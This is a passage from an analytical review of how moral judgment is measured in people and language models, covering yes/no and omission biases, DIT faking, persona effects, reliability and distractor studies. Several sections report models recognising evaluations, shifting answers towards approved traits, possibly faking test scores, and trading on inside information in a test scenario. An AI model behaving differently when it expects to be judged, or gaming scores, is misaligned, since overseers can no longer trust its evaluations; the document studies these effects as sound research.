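*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a strong preference for inaction in models. The study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, and in these the models chose more altruistically than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and in these the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this happened whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

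A second study, with 474 people, also varied the wording of the questions. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's recommendation, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. Cheung and colleagues name GPT-4o as the exception in an earlier abstract. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

To endorse pushing the man off the footbridge, a model usually has to favor acting and answer "yes". A model biased toward inaction and toward answering "no" will therefore look deontological when its answers to trolley problems are counted, even if the rule against killing has little influence on them. Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training had neither, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments.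 Chatbot training probably introduced the biases, at least in Llama.

The bias towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever they are asked, as people often do in surveys, and found the opposite. In English, replacing neutral labels (A and B) with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

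Asking whether a model approves of an action and then whether it opposes it reveals an inconsistency but not its cause. The model may favour a word, favour whichever answer comes first or last, or tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these biases by changing the order of the answers and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, using 1.35 million trials of ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of −.91, of which −.70 was towards the word "no" and −.21 towards the last answer. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total bias of only −.08 and would have passed an ordinary consistency check, but with neutral labels it had a bias of .42 towards affirming the proposal.

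Huang instead lets the model answer in its own words and has another model record which option it chose. Two recording models from different families recorded the same choice for 99.3% of the answers. The choices also correlated with the tested models' numerical ratings of each option (median .87). Free answers remove the bias towards a word, but a model can still favour inaction.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to measure that preference with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in the road in great pain. The question in the first version is whether the driver will have a friend kill the deer, and in the second, whether the driver will stop a friend who is about to kill it. If a model answers "no" to both, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission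 bias. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and it was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These rates probably overestimate omission bias in general. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of philosopher gave conflicting answers. The eight models in the main analysis averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set. "No" also means inaction in both versions, so a model that merely favours the word "no" would count as biased towards omission. Adding the question "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would distinguish a preference for "no" from omission bias.

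Asking the eight models to reason step by step cut the rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14% but raised the rate of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. The share of consistent pairs therefore rose only from 64% to 72%. A researcher who measured only omission bias would have overestimated the improvement.

### The Oxford scale as a benchmark

As early as 2022, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* applied the Oxford scale to Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, used the scale on 15 chat models. They wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the answer scale reversed, and asked each question ten times in each version. Some of the models' averages appear below with those of 282 people who took the original scale.

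| Test-taker | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of their 30 averages because the answers varied too much. In the remaining averages, nine of 11 models approved of instrumental harm significantly less than people did, and ten of 14 endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more. Kahane's distinction is therefore useful for models too, since most of these models would look non-utilitarian if judged only by their answers to trolley problems, yet they agree more than people do with the demanding, generous part of utilitarianism. The larger models came closer to people on beneficence, and two of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, fell below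 the human average.

The significance tests make the results look more certain than they are. Each model's harm score comes from 240 answers to only four statements, and repeating each one 60 times doesn't show how the model would respond to a fifth. To address this, the researchers had GPT-4 write more statements and kept 90 after three experts reviewed them. Nine of the models responded to the new set, and their averages were mostly similar.

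Reversing the answer scale doesn't remove a tendency to agree with statements, because agreement still counts as the utilitarian answer to all nine statements. *MAEBE* (2025) added questions that reverse both the statement and the scale. These would expose a model that agrees with nearly everything, because it would endorse both a statement and its opposite.

### Fitting the human models to a language model

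Studies that fit process dissociation or the CNI model to language models' own answers are hard to find. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) applies process dissociation to people to measure how talking to a model affects them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) comes closer. It found that models accepted sacrifices more readily when deliberating in groups than alone, and used further sets of scenarios to check whether the cause was greater sensitivity to outcomes, less sensitivity to norms or a general tendency to act.

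Process dissociation may add little for well-behaved chatbots. If a model rejects every pointless harm, *U* is the share of beneficial harms that it accepts, and *D* equals 1 as long as it rejects at least one beneficial harm. Beyond confirming that the model rejects pointless harms, the method then only repeats the trolley count. *D* can also be very unstable. Suppose a model rejects all of 100 pointless harms and three of 100 beneficial ones, so that *D* is .03 / .03 = 1. If it accepts a single pointless harm, *U* falls only from .97 to .96, but *D* falls to .03 / .04 = .75.

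The CNI design suits models better because following the norm requires action in half of its versions. Its standard questions would need to change, though. They take forms such as "Would you give the student the medication in this case?", so "no" always means inaction, and any bias towards the word "no" would be counted in *I* as a preference for inaction. Researchers could ask each question in two ways, with "yes" meaning action in one and inaction in the other. Twelve stories in four versions, each with two wordings, make 96 questions. Asking each 20 times would take 1,920 calls, compared with 5,940 per model for Marraffini and colleagues' full benchmark.

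The parameters are harder to apply to language models than the questions are. They describe a process in which consequences, then norms, then inaction can settle a choice, and nothing suggests that a language model follows that order. A language model that acts half of the time overall may also act every time in half of the stories or half of the time in every story, and the CNI model would assign both patterns the same parameters. Researchers should therefore report the rate of action for every version of each story and the differences between those rates. A 20-point change in the rate when the consequences change is informative whatever process produced it.

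An experiment could show whether the parameters mean anything more. Researchers could instruct a model not to intervene in other people's affairs unless it has to, and see whether *I* rises while *C* and *N* stay the same. They could also instruct it to give more weight to the number of people affected, which should raise only *C*. If every instruction changed all three, the parameters would not correspond to separate influences on that model's answers. The researchers should also ask the model which option leads to fewer deaths and which norm applies, since a model that misreads the story would look insensitive to whatever it missed.

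## Test-takers who know what the test rewards

A bias towards "no" or towards inaction can distort a score without anyone intending it. Test-takers can also change their scores on purpose if they have some idea of what earns points. In the early 1980s, the social psychologist Nicholas Emler suspected that people could score well on the DIT just by knowing how a left-winger talks.

### Answering as a radical

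Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) recruited university students who called themselves left-wing, moderate or right-wing. Each took the DIT twice, once answering as themselves and once answering as a conservative or a radical would. The left-wing students had the highest P scores when answering as themselves, but the moderate and right-wing students raised theirs by answering as a radical would.

According to Kohlberg's theory, this shouldn't have worked, because people who reason at Stage 4 don't yet understand Stage 5 arguments and can't gain that understanding by pretending. If right-wing students could pick out postconventional items when asked to answer as radicals, something other than limited ability had kept their scores down. They may have understood the items all along and found them unconvincing. Or they may have gone by political tone without following the argument, since a question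 about whether laws are "getting in the way" sounds like something a radical would ask. Emler and his colleagues concluded that moral reasoning and political attitude are "by and large one and the same thing".

*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (Markoulis, 1989) tested this interpretation on 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture. The study is read as supporting Emler, but activists are an easy case for his interpretation because they know better than most people what each side would say.

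Accounting researchers also use the DIT heavily, and Fisher and Sweeney worried that it underrates accountants, who are fairly conservative. *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes three of Fisher and Sweeney's studies. In the first, 112 accounting students took the test as themselves and, two weeks later, as someone extremely liberal or extremely conservative. Scores rose in the liberal role and fell in the conservative one. A second study, with 137 students, had a similar result.

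The third study involved no acting. Some of the 221 students took the DIT as usual, while the others were told that it measures moral judgment and asked to find the statements "designed to represent the highest level". Conservatives scored higher with these instructions than with the standard ones, and liberals scored somewhat lower, which eliminated the liberals' lead. Fisher and Sweeney concluded that conservatives recognise the high-scoring items but avoid them as too liberal, while some liberals choose them for their politics without following the argument. The evidence about liberals is weak, since their drop was significant only at the loose threshold of p < .10. In *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), Fisher and Sweeney complain that researchers in their field rarely question the test's validity.

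Rest's group acknowledged that acting a part changes scores. Barnett and Rest had already studied faking on the DIT with Jean Evens in 1995. In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) replied to a later study by Emler that such experiments clearly show that instructions can move DIT scores, but provide no direct evidence about the test's validity. This reply has some merit. A bathroom scale still measures weight even though a person can raise the reading by holding a suitcase. Emler's worry, however, is that left-wing students raise their scores by acting a part every time they take the test.

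### Why some people could not fake

Other experiments found that people could not raise their scores. In 1975, McGeorge had people take the DIT twice, sometimes telling them to fake good or fake bad. Faking bad lowered scores, but faking good made no significant difference. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high principles of justice would, and they could not raise their scores either.

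McGeorge's result may not prove, as Bernardi and colleagues think it does, that people can't identify arguments above their own stage. People who take a test of moral judgment may already be trying to look good, so telling them to do so may change nothing. That instruction also doesn't hint at which items the key rewards. "Answer as a radical" does, which may be why Emler's students succeeded and McGeorge's didn't. Hau's students were young enough that they may really have lacked the ability.

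Bernardi and colleagues also repeated the political role-play with 115 first- and second-year students, and neither role changed scores significantly. Self-described liberals even scored slightly lower than conservatives. The researchers attribute the earlier findings to Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point scale of political views, which counted only the midpoint as moderate. On a nine-point scale with three points each for liberals, moderates and conservatives, 31% of a separate sample of 569 students would have been in a different group.

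Their own data count against this explanation, because regrouping the 115 students by Fisher and Sweeney's rule left the results unchanged. The difference more likely arose because of the students, many of whom may not have known which items a liberal would put first. They averaged 27.4 on a three-story version of the DIT, hardly more than the 25 or so that random ranking would earn.

### What remains after controlling for politics

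Rest's group had a better argument than the finding that some people failed to fake their scores. They accepted that DIT scores usually correlate with liberal attitudes at .40 to .60, so the two share 16% to 36% of their variance. They expected some connection, because moving from conventional to postconventional thinking means holding authorities to account instead of supporting them without question. But they argued that if the DIT measured only politics, it should predict nothing once politics is held constant.

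Narvaez, Getz and colleagues tested this in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (1999) at two churches, one liberal and one conservative, in the same neighbourhood of Minnesota's Twin Cities. The 96 members whose answers they analysed took the DIT, rated themselves from liberal to conservative on a five-point scale, and filled in a questionnaire about literal Christian belief. The members also gave their views on 40 statements about civil liberties, including one about banning books by people involved in "un-American activities".

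DIT scores correlated .65 with support for civil liberties, more than church membership did (.52). The DIT, political identity and religious belief together accounted for 62% of the variance in these views, and each contributed independently. Education can't explain the result, since the conservative congregation was the better educated of the two. The same three measures also predicted these views in a sample of 62 students, although political identity was the strongest predictor there.

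In the DIT2 study, Rest and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 190 people of widely varying education. DIT2 scores correlated .50 with views on civil liberties, and .51 after the researchers controlled for political identity and religious belief. When they controlled for education instead, the correlation fell to .28.

The .51 looks decisive, but a single question is a crude measure of someone's politics. Suppose that political outlook is the only thing the DIT measures. Let it correlate .70 with DIT scores, .80 with views on civil liberties and .60 with people's answer to the single question. The DIT will then correlate .70 × .80 = .56 with the views and .70 × .60 = .42 with the self-rating, and the self-rating will correlate .80 × .60 = .48 with the views. Holding the self-rating constant leaves a partial correlation of

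(.56 − .42 × .48) / √[(1 − .42²) × (1 − .48²)] = .36 / .80 ≈ .45

So a test of nothing but politics could come close to the result that Rest's group reported, partly because the civil liberties questionnaire used as the outcome is itself political. Its 30 statements were chosen from 112 controversial ones because they best separated a group known for defending civil liberties from a group that defended them selectively.

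The DIT2 sample does give the DIT some support. No two of the three predictors correlated above .28, and a pure measure of politics should correlate more strongly than that with people's own description of their politics. An ethics course could provide stronger evidence if it raised DIT scores without changing students' political views, because Emler would have trouble explaining that result.

Changing the items would be more direct. Narvaez and colleagues insist that postconventional thinking can criticise the left as well as the right, and they count communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel as postconventional. If so, it should be possible to write principled items that appeal to conservatives. Here are four examples I invented for a dilemma about whether a town should close its main street for a church procession.

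| | Sounds conservative | Sounds liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Principled | Could every group keep its traditions alive on the same terms? | Would people accept this rule if they might turn out to be in the minority? |
| Conventional | Hasn't the procession always used this street? | Don't open-minded people nowadays object to this sort of thing? |

Someone playing a radical would move from the left column to the right. If the test measures reasoning, the share of principled choices should stay about the same.

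### Lind's test of both sides

The German psychologist Georg Lind built a similar balance into his Moral Judgment Test, which he later renamed the Moral Competence Test. It has two dilemmas. In one, workers break into their firm's offices to find proof that managers have been eavesdropping on them. In the other, a doctor helps a dying patient to end her life. For each dilemma, people say whether the act was right, then rate six arguments in its favour and six against, with one argument on each side for each of Kohlberg's stages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that is explained by the stage of the arguments. A person who rates arguments only by which side they support scores 0.

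A smaller version with four arguments shows how this works. Both of these invented people think the workers were right.

| | Weak argument for | Strong argument for | Weak argument against | Strong argument against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | +3 | +4 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| Tomas | −2 | +4 | −4 | +2 | 90 |

Each person's ratings average zero, so the total variation is the sum of their squares, which for Tomas is 4 + 16 + 16 + 4 = 40. He gives strong arguments an average of +3 and weak ones −3. If his ratings depended on quality alone, all four would be 3 points from zero, for a sum of 4 × 9 = 36, so quality accounts for 36 / 40, or 90%, of the variation. Clara's total is 50, but her averages for strong and weak arguments are only +0.5 and −0.5, so quality accounts for 4 × 0.25 = 1 out of 50, or 2%. She rates the other side's arguments almost the same whether they are strong or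 weak.

Lind holds that people cannot fake this score upward, because they would have to recognise the better arguments on both sides, which is the ability he wants to measure. Emler's method should not raise this score, since someone playing a committed radical would rate arguments by the side they support, as Clara does.

However, the claim holds only if test-takers don't know the scoring key. Anyone who can match the arguments to Kohlberg's stages can rate them by stage and score 100 without caring about any of the arguments. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the ratings. A person who gave every weak argument +3 and every strong one −3 would also get 100, so researchers have to look separately at which arguments people preferred.

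A language model trained on decades of writing about Kohlberg may well be able to sort the 24 arguments by stage while taking the test, which few people could do. To find out, researchers could ask a model for the ratings in the usual way and then again after explaining the scoring rule. If the score rises sharply, that model, at least, can fake a higher score. If the score was close to 100 from the start, researchers couldn't use the experiment to distinguish competence from familiarity with the stages, and they would need new arguments whose stage is harder to spot.

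### Language models in character

One sentence is enough to get a model to play a radical. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) had 15 models answer the MFQ as 100 different personas. Each model answered each of the 30 questions ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, all since superseded.

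Costa and colleagues measure two kinds of variation in a model's ratings. The first is how much a rating changes when the model answers the same question again in the same role. Moral robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of these repeated ratings. The second is how much ratings change from role to role. If a model's average ratings of a question about authority are 2 as a nurse, 3 as a soldier and 4 as a priest, the standard deviation across the three roles is 0.82. Moral susceptibility is the average of this standard deviation over all the questions.

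Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, 108, so its repeated ratings had an average standard deviation of less than 0.01 on the six-point scale. For DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4, robustness was about 3.3 and the standard deviation about 0.30. The term "robustness" is a little misleading, because a model can score high on it without resisting the role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each character's answers very consistently, but it changed its answers with the character as much as most models did. Its susceptibility was 0.75, in the middle of a range from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

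Averages across all the models show how far a role can move the profile. Costa and colleagues picked the three personas below because they caused large shifts.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Persona 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Persona 86 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

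Costa and colleagues found that models from the same company had similar robustness, so they attribute robustness to the later stages of training, where companies differ most. They found no such pattern for susceptibility, which is partly why they attribute it to the initial training on text. This second inference is weak because they may have missed a real effect. Company accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, but this was not statistically significant in a sample of only 15 models from six companies.

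People can play roles on the MFQ too. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked people to answer it as a typical liberal and as a typical conservative. Participants correctly rated liberals higher on care and fairness and conservatives higher on the other three foundations, but they exaggerated the differences. A researcher who wants to know whether a model plays a conservative as people do should therefore compare it with people playing conservatives, because real conservatives answer more moderately.

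The top row of the table is more relevant to the political confound. Without a persona, the models rate care and fairness far above loyalty, authority and sanctity, as liberals tend to. Emler's objection therefore also applies to models' DIT scores. GPT-4's P score in the graduate range could reflect its reasoning, or a left-leaning tendency that happens to match the scoring key. Repeating Emler's experiment on current models would show how much playing a political role changes their scores, and the procession items would show whether they still favor a principled argument when it sounds conservative.

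The reply by Thoma and colleagues is weaker for models than for people. A student who stops acting returns to her own views, which the DIT is meant to record. It is less clear that a model's answers are more its own without a persona than with one, because developers train it to play a helpful assistant. The default profile is still worth measuring because most users interact with the assistant, but it describes a model under one set of instructions.

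### Looking good

Some test-takers give whatever answer they think others will approve of. Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that language models do this on a standard personality questionnaire. They varied the number of questions in each prompt. As the number rose and the test became more obvious, the models' answers moved further towards traits that people like, such as agreeableness. GPT-4's scores shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. The models are long out of date, but moral questionnaires offer more opportunity to answer this way, because the approved answer is often the one that scores.

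Psychologists try to catch test-takers who give the answers a test rewards by using desirability scales, which ask about virtues that almost nobody has. A person who claims never to have dropped litter or covered up a mistake is probably exaggerating, and researchers can discount or correct their other answers. The scales don't transfer well to chatbots, because a chatbot that denies ever having dropped litter is telling the truth. It would make more sense to ask about a chatbot's own conduct, such as whether it ever states things it isn't sure of, but researchers would need records of that conduct to know which answers are too good to be true.

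An instructed-faking baseline avoids the problem. Researchers give a model the same test with ordinary instructions, with instructions to score as high as it can, and with instructions to score as low as it can. Suppose that its P scores are 55, 80 and 10. The model could have scored 25 points more, so its ordinary answers were not simply its best attempt to match the scoring key. If the ordinary score were 79, it might reflect either the considerations that the model normally favours or an attempt to score well, and researchers could not tell which from the test. McGeorge's results have the same ambiguity, because instructions to fake good did not change the scores. People should take all three versions as well.

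### Published items and new ones

Models may also have been trained on the particular test. Researchers have discussed the Heinz dilemma in print for decades, and the 1999 article on DIT2 prints the whole famine story with its 12 items. One check is to give a model the first few items of a published story and ask for the rest. If it reproduces them word for word, they were in its training data. A model that can't may still have been trained on them, and may have learned from commentary which kinds of item count as postconventional.

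New dilemmas are the obvious remedy, and Rest's group encouraged other researchers to write them for groups such as dentists, accountants or teachers. For models, a new story is useful only until someone publishes it, so researchers need a steady supply of new stories or a private set. They should also include a few old stories of similar difficulty, because a model that does much better on the old ones is probably relying on memory.

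Replacing the old dilemmas with new ones barely changes how strongly scores correlate with political views. When Rest and colleagues scored both versions with the newer methods, the correlation with views on civil liberties was .54 for the old dilemmas and .50 for the new ones. New dilemmas also do little to keep style from affecting scores, since a model that has learned which kind of argument earns points can look for that kind in any story.

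### Knowing that it is a test

A model can also recognise a test it has never seen before. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being evaluated, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). People taking the DIT nearly always know they are being tested, so this awareness doesn't make a score meaningless, but it does mean the score describes how the test-taker answers when it expects to be judged.

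Psychologists deal with this by disguising a study's purpose, for instance by mixing the questions they care about with others. For a model, researchers could put the moral problem inside an ordinary job. They might ask it to polish a landlord's letter to a departing tenant, in which the landlord leaves out the deposit he owes her, and see whether the model mentions the deposit. In half of the trials, they would add a line saying that the task is part of an ethics evaluation. The letter and the request would stay the same, so any difference in how often the model mentions the deposit would come from the added line.

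A large difference would show that scores from labelled tests are too high. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. The model may behave the same way whether or not it expects to be judged, or it may have recognized the unlabelled trials as tests. Researchers ask human participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. They can ask a model too, but its answer is one more self-report, and the question reveals that there was something to notice.

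## Whether the same test-taker gets the same score twice

A model given the same letter and request twice may mention the tenant's deposit the first time and leave it out the second. People are inconsistent too, and one result is weak evidence about any test-taker whose answers change that easily.

Chance can affect a score in several ways, so psychologists distinguish several kinds of reliability. Retest reliability compares scores when the same people repeat a test, internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) measures whether the test's parts agree, scorer reliability compares scorers, and parallel-form reliability correlates two versions with different items. The last applies to the interchangeable forms in *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*, which let an interviewer test someone again without repeating the Heinz story. Scorer reliability matters a great deal for Kohlberg's interview but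 hardly at all for the DIT, which is scored by arithmetic.

A test can do better on one kind of reliability than on another. *The moral justification scale* describes a questionnaire with separate scores for care and justice. The care score had the higher alpha (.75 against .64), but the justice score had the higher retest correlation after about two weeks (.69 against .61). The differences are small and could be due to chance, but a researcher who reported only alpha would have called care the more reliable score.

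In 1974 the psychologists William Kurtines and Esther Greif complained that researchers had published almost nothing about the reliability of Kohlberg's interview and that its scoring was not standardised. Three years later, Rubin and Trotter found a retest correlation of only .44. Kohlberg's group then produced its standard manual and in 1983 reported retest correlations above .90. Elm and Weber consider the newer version's reliability well within acceptable limits. Weber also found no difference in stage between managers who took the interview aloud and managers who wrote their answers. But he compared two separate groups, so the result doesn't show whether any one manager would get the same stage both ways.

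### How precise a DIT score is

Rest and colleagues calculate the DIT's alpha from whole stories because the item rankings within a story depend on each other, since only one item can be ranked first. Alpha was .76 for the P score on the original six stories and .81 for the N2 score on DIT2's five stories. Both values are close to the original DIT's retest correlations.

These figures are adequate for comparing groups but leave a lot of uncertainty about individuals. P scores in the DIT2 study had a standard deviation of 17.19, so with a reliability of .76 the standard error of one person's score is

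17.19 × √(1 − .76) ≈ 8.4

Someone who scores 45 therefore has a 95% range of roughly 28 to 62, which stretches from the high-school average to the graduate one.

Unreliability also weakens the correlation between two tests, since random error in one has nothing to do with random error in the other. Psychologists call this attenuation, and they correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The original DIT (P score) and DIT2 (N2) correlated .71, so the corrected figure is

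.71 / √(.76 × .81) ≈ .90

Rest and colleagues report a correlation of .95 to .99 between the two tests after correcting for unreliability, depending on the scoring index and the sample used to estimate reliability. For example, when both tests were scored with N2 and the newer checks on careless answers, the observed correlation was .79. If both tests had a reliability of .81, the corrected correlation would be about .98. The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates, and if they are too low it can even produce a correlation above 1. The sample also ranged from ninth graders to graduate students, which raises the correlation between any two measures of development. When the researchers held education constant, the observed correlation fell from .79 to .62.

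Putting all 11 stories together raised alpha to .90, but the correlation with education rose only from .69 to .73. Rest and colleagues found this paradoxical and speculated that each story taps a different part of morality. Standard reliability theory predicts both numbers without that assumption. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, making a test with an alpha of .81 longer by a factor of 2.2 (from five stories to 11) gives

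(2.2 × .81) / (1 + 1.2 × .81) ≈ .90

A test's correlations with other measures grow only with the square root of its reliability, so raising reliability from .81 to .90 would raise a correlation of .69 to about .73. Adding more questions of the same kind to a benchmark should likewise improve alpha a lot but validity only slightly.

### The same dilemma a week later

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had 122 adults judge sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at .66. In two further studies, of 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how readily people accept sacrifices. The contexts affected people's judgments, but how people ranked relative to one another stayed largely the same, and their combined judgments were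 almost perfectly consistent.

Many answers can change even when the correlation is .66. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to the MFQ and a similar questionnaire, despite expecting them to be less stable because dilemmas are designed to be hard. The thesis is part of a larger project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 288 people rated six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to remember. The average correlation was again .66, yet 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, which means the person reversed their verdict.

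Some participants who changed a rating might have thought of a better argument in the meantime. But when 241 of the participants came back for a third round, those who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again than those who had not. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Carelessness, mood or real indecision probably caused most of the rest, but researchers can't distinguish between these using the study's data. Averaging over many dilemmas removes much of this noise, so researchers shouldn't classify anyone as a utilitarian based on one trolley problem.

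### Which answers to throw away

Some people are inconsistent because they aren't taking the test seriously. Rest and colleagues have seen DIT answer sheets on which the marks formed a Christmas tree. To find such people, they look for high rankings of nonsense items, random answers, missing answers, and the same rating for nearly every item.

The check for random answers compares rankings with ratings, so someone who ranks item 10 first but rates item 3 as more important has been inconsistent. The procedure introduced with DIT2 counts 4 points for each inconsistency with the first-ranked item, 3 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. It excludes anyone with more than 200 of a possible 600 points. The researchers found this cutoff by trial and error, using fake answer sheets filled in from random numbers or in geometric patterns. They wanted to catch every fake without weakening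 the correlations they expected from a valid test.

Of the 200 people who took both versions, the old checks removed 46 (23%) and the new ones removed eight (4%). The difference was greatest among ninth graders, of whom the old checks removed 58% and the new ones 11%. The new checks produced stronger correlations despite being looser. Rest and colleagues suggest that the old checks had removed so many of the lowest scorers that the remaining sample was too uniform, the same narrow-range problem as in the studies of gifted adolescents. This explanation is plausible, but the stronger correlations are weak support for the new cutoff because the researchers chose it partly to avoid weakening them.

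People who test language models also discard answers. Tanmay and colleagues dropped a dilemma that most of their models would not answer, and others discard answers that their software can't parse. This can change a ranking. For example, a benchmark might have 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. One model answers everything and gets 72 easy and eight hard questions right, for a score of 80%. Another also gets 72 easy ones right, but refuses 15 of the hard ones and gets two of the other five right. If refusals are excluded, it scores 74 out of 85, or 87%. Both models got 40% of the hard questions they answered right, so the second scores higher only because it refused most of the hard questions.

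Refusals also differ from Christmas trees in that they may be deliberate moral responses, such as declining to help with a lethal overdose. An answer that the software can't parse may still be clear to a person. Researchers should report how many answers of each kind they discarded for each model, and give the scores with and without them.

### What counts as a retest for a model

People remember the first test, so psychologists wait a week or change the names before retesting. A model normally has no memory of the last conversation when it starts a new one, and researchers can repeat a question a thousand times in an afternoon, but they have to decide what should stay the same each time.

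| What changes | Closest equivalent for people | What a different answer may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the sample | A retest with no memory of the first | Chance in the choice of words |
| The wording of the prompt | A parallel form | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| The order of the options | Two printings of one questionnaire | A preference for a position |
| The version of the model | A retest after years of schooling | A real change, or a different test-taker |

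*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests how much results vary between repeated runs, using a published scenario in which a model can trade shares on inside information. At a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word), the rate of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points across six runs of 300 trials. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest run, it is about what chance would produce. Setting the temperature to zero should have reduced this variation but didn't. Changing the temperature could have a much larger effect. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of trials at zero and 53.3% at 0.6.

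The researchers then changed details such as the company's name, the names of the software tools and the wording of the messages, running 300 trials for each variant. Llama 3.3 70B never traded illegally when the company had certain names, but did so in 88.7% of trials when it had others. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in 27,000 trials. Libert and colleagues point out that these three models may be robustly honest or may have learned to recognise this scenario.

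To avoid that ambiguity, they wrote three new scenarios and tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each scenario had five wordings meant to preserve every morally relevant fact. With the stakes held constant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same action up to 99 percentage points more often with one wording than with another. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. Treating these gaps as inconsistency assumes that the five wordings are equivalent, which is an old problem with parallel forms. A phrase that makes a danger sound more urgent could reasonably change the answer. Having people respond to all five wordings would help settle whether they are equivalent.

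A model that gives stable answers under one kind of rewording may not do so under another. According to Libert and colleagues, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that verdicts that stayed the same after small changes of vocabulary still reversed when the story's point of view or the evaluation procedure changed.

### Adding a picnic or a bad smell

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) kept the moral question the same and put something irrelevant before it. It followed experiments in which people seemed more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute what such experiments show.

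The researchers collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. They added the texts to the MoralChoice scenarios, to 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank collection, and to 250 personal conflicts from Reddit. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

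In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the texts changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the type of text. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the decent action by 30 points. The largest effect was on Norm Bank, where unpleasant texts raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling an action wrong by 48 points. Images had similar but generally weaker effects. On the longer Reddit stories, the changes were still large but had no consistent direction across models.

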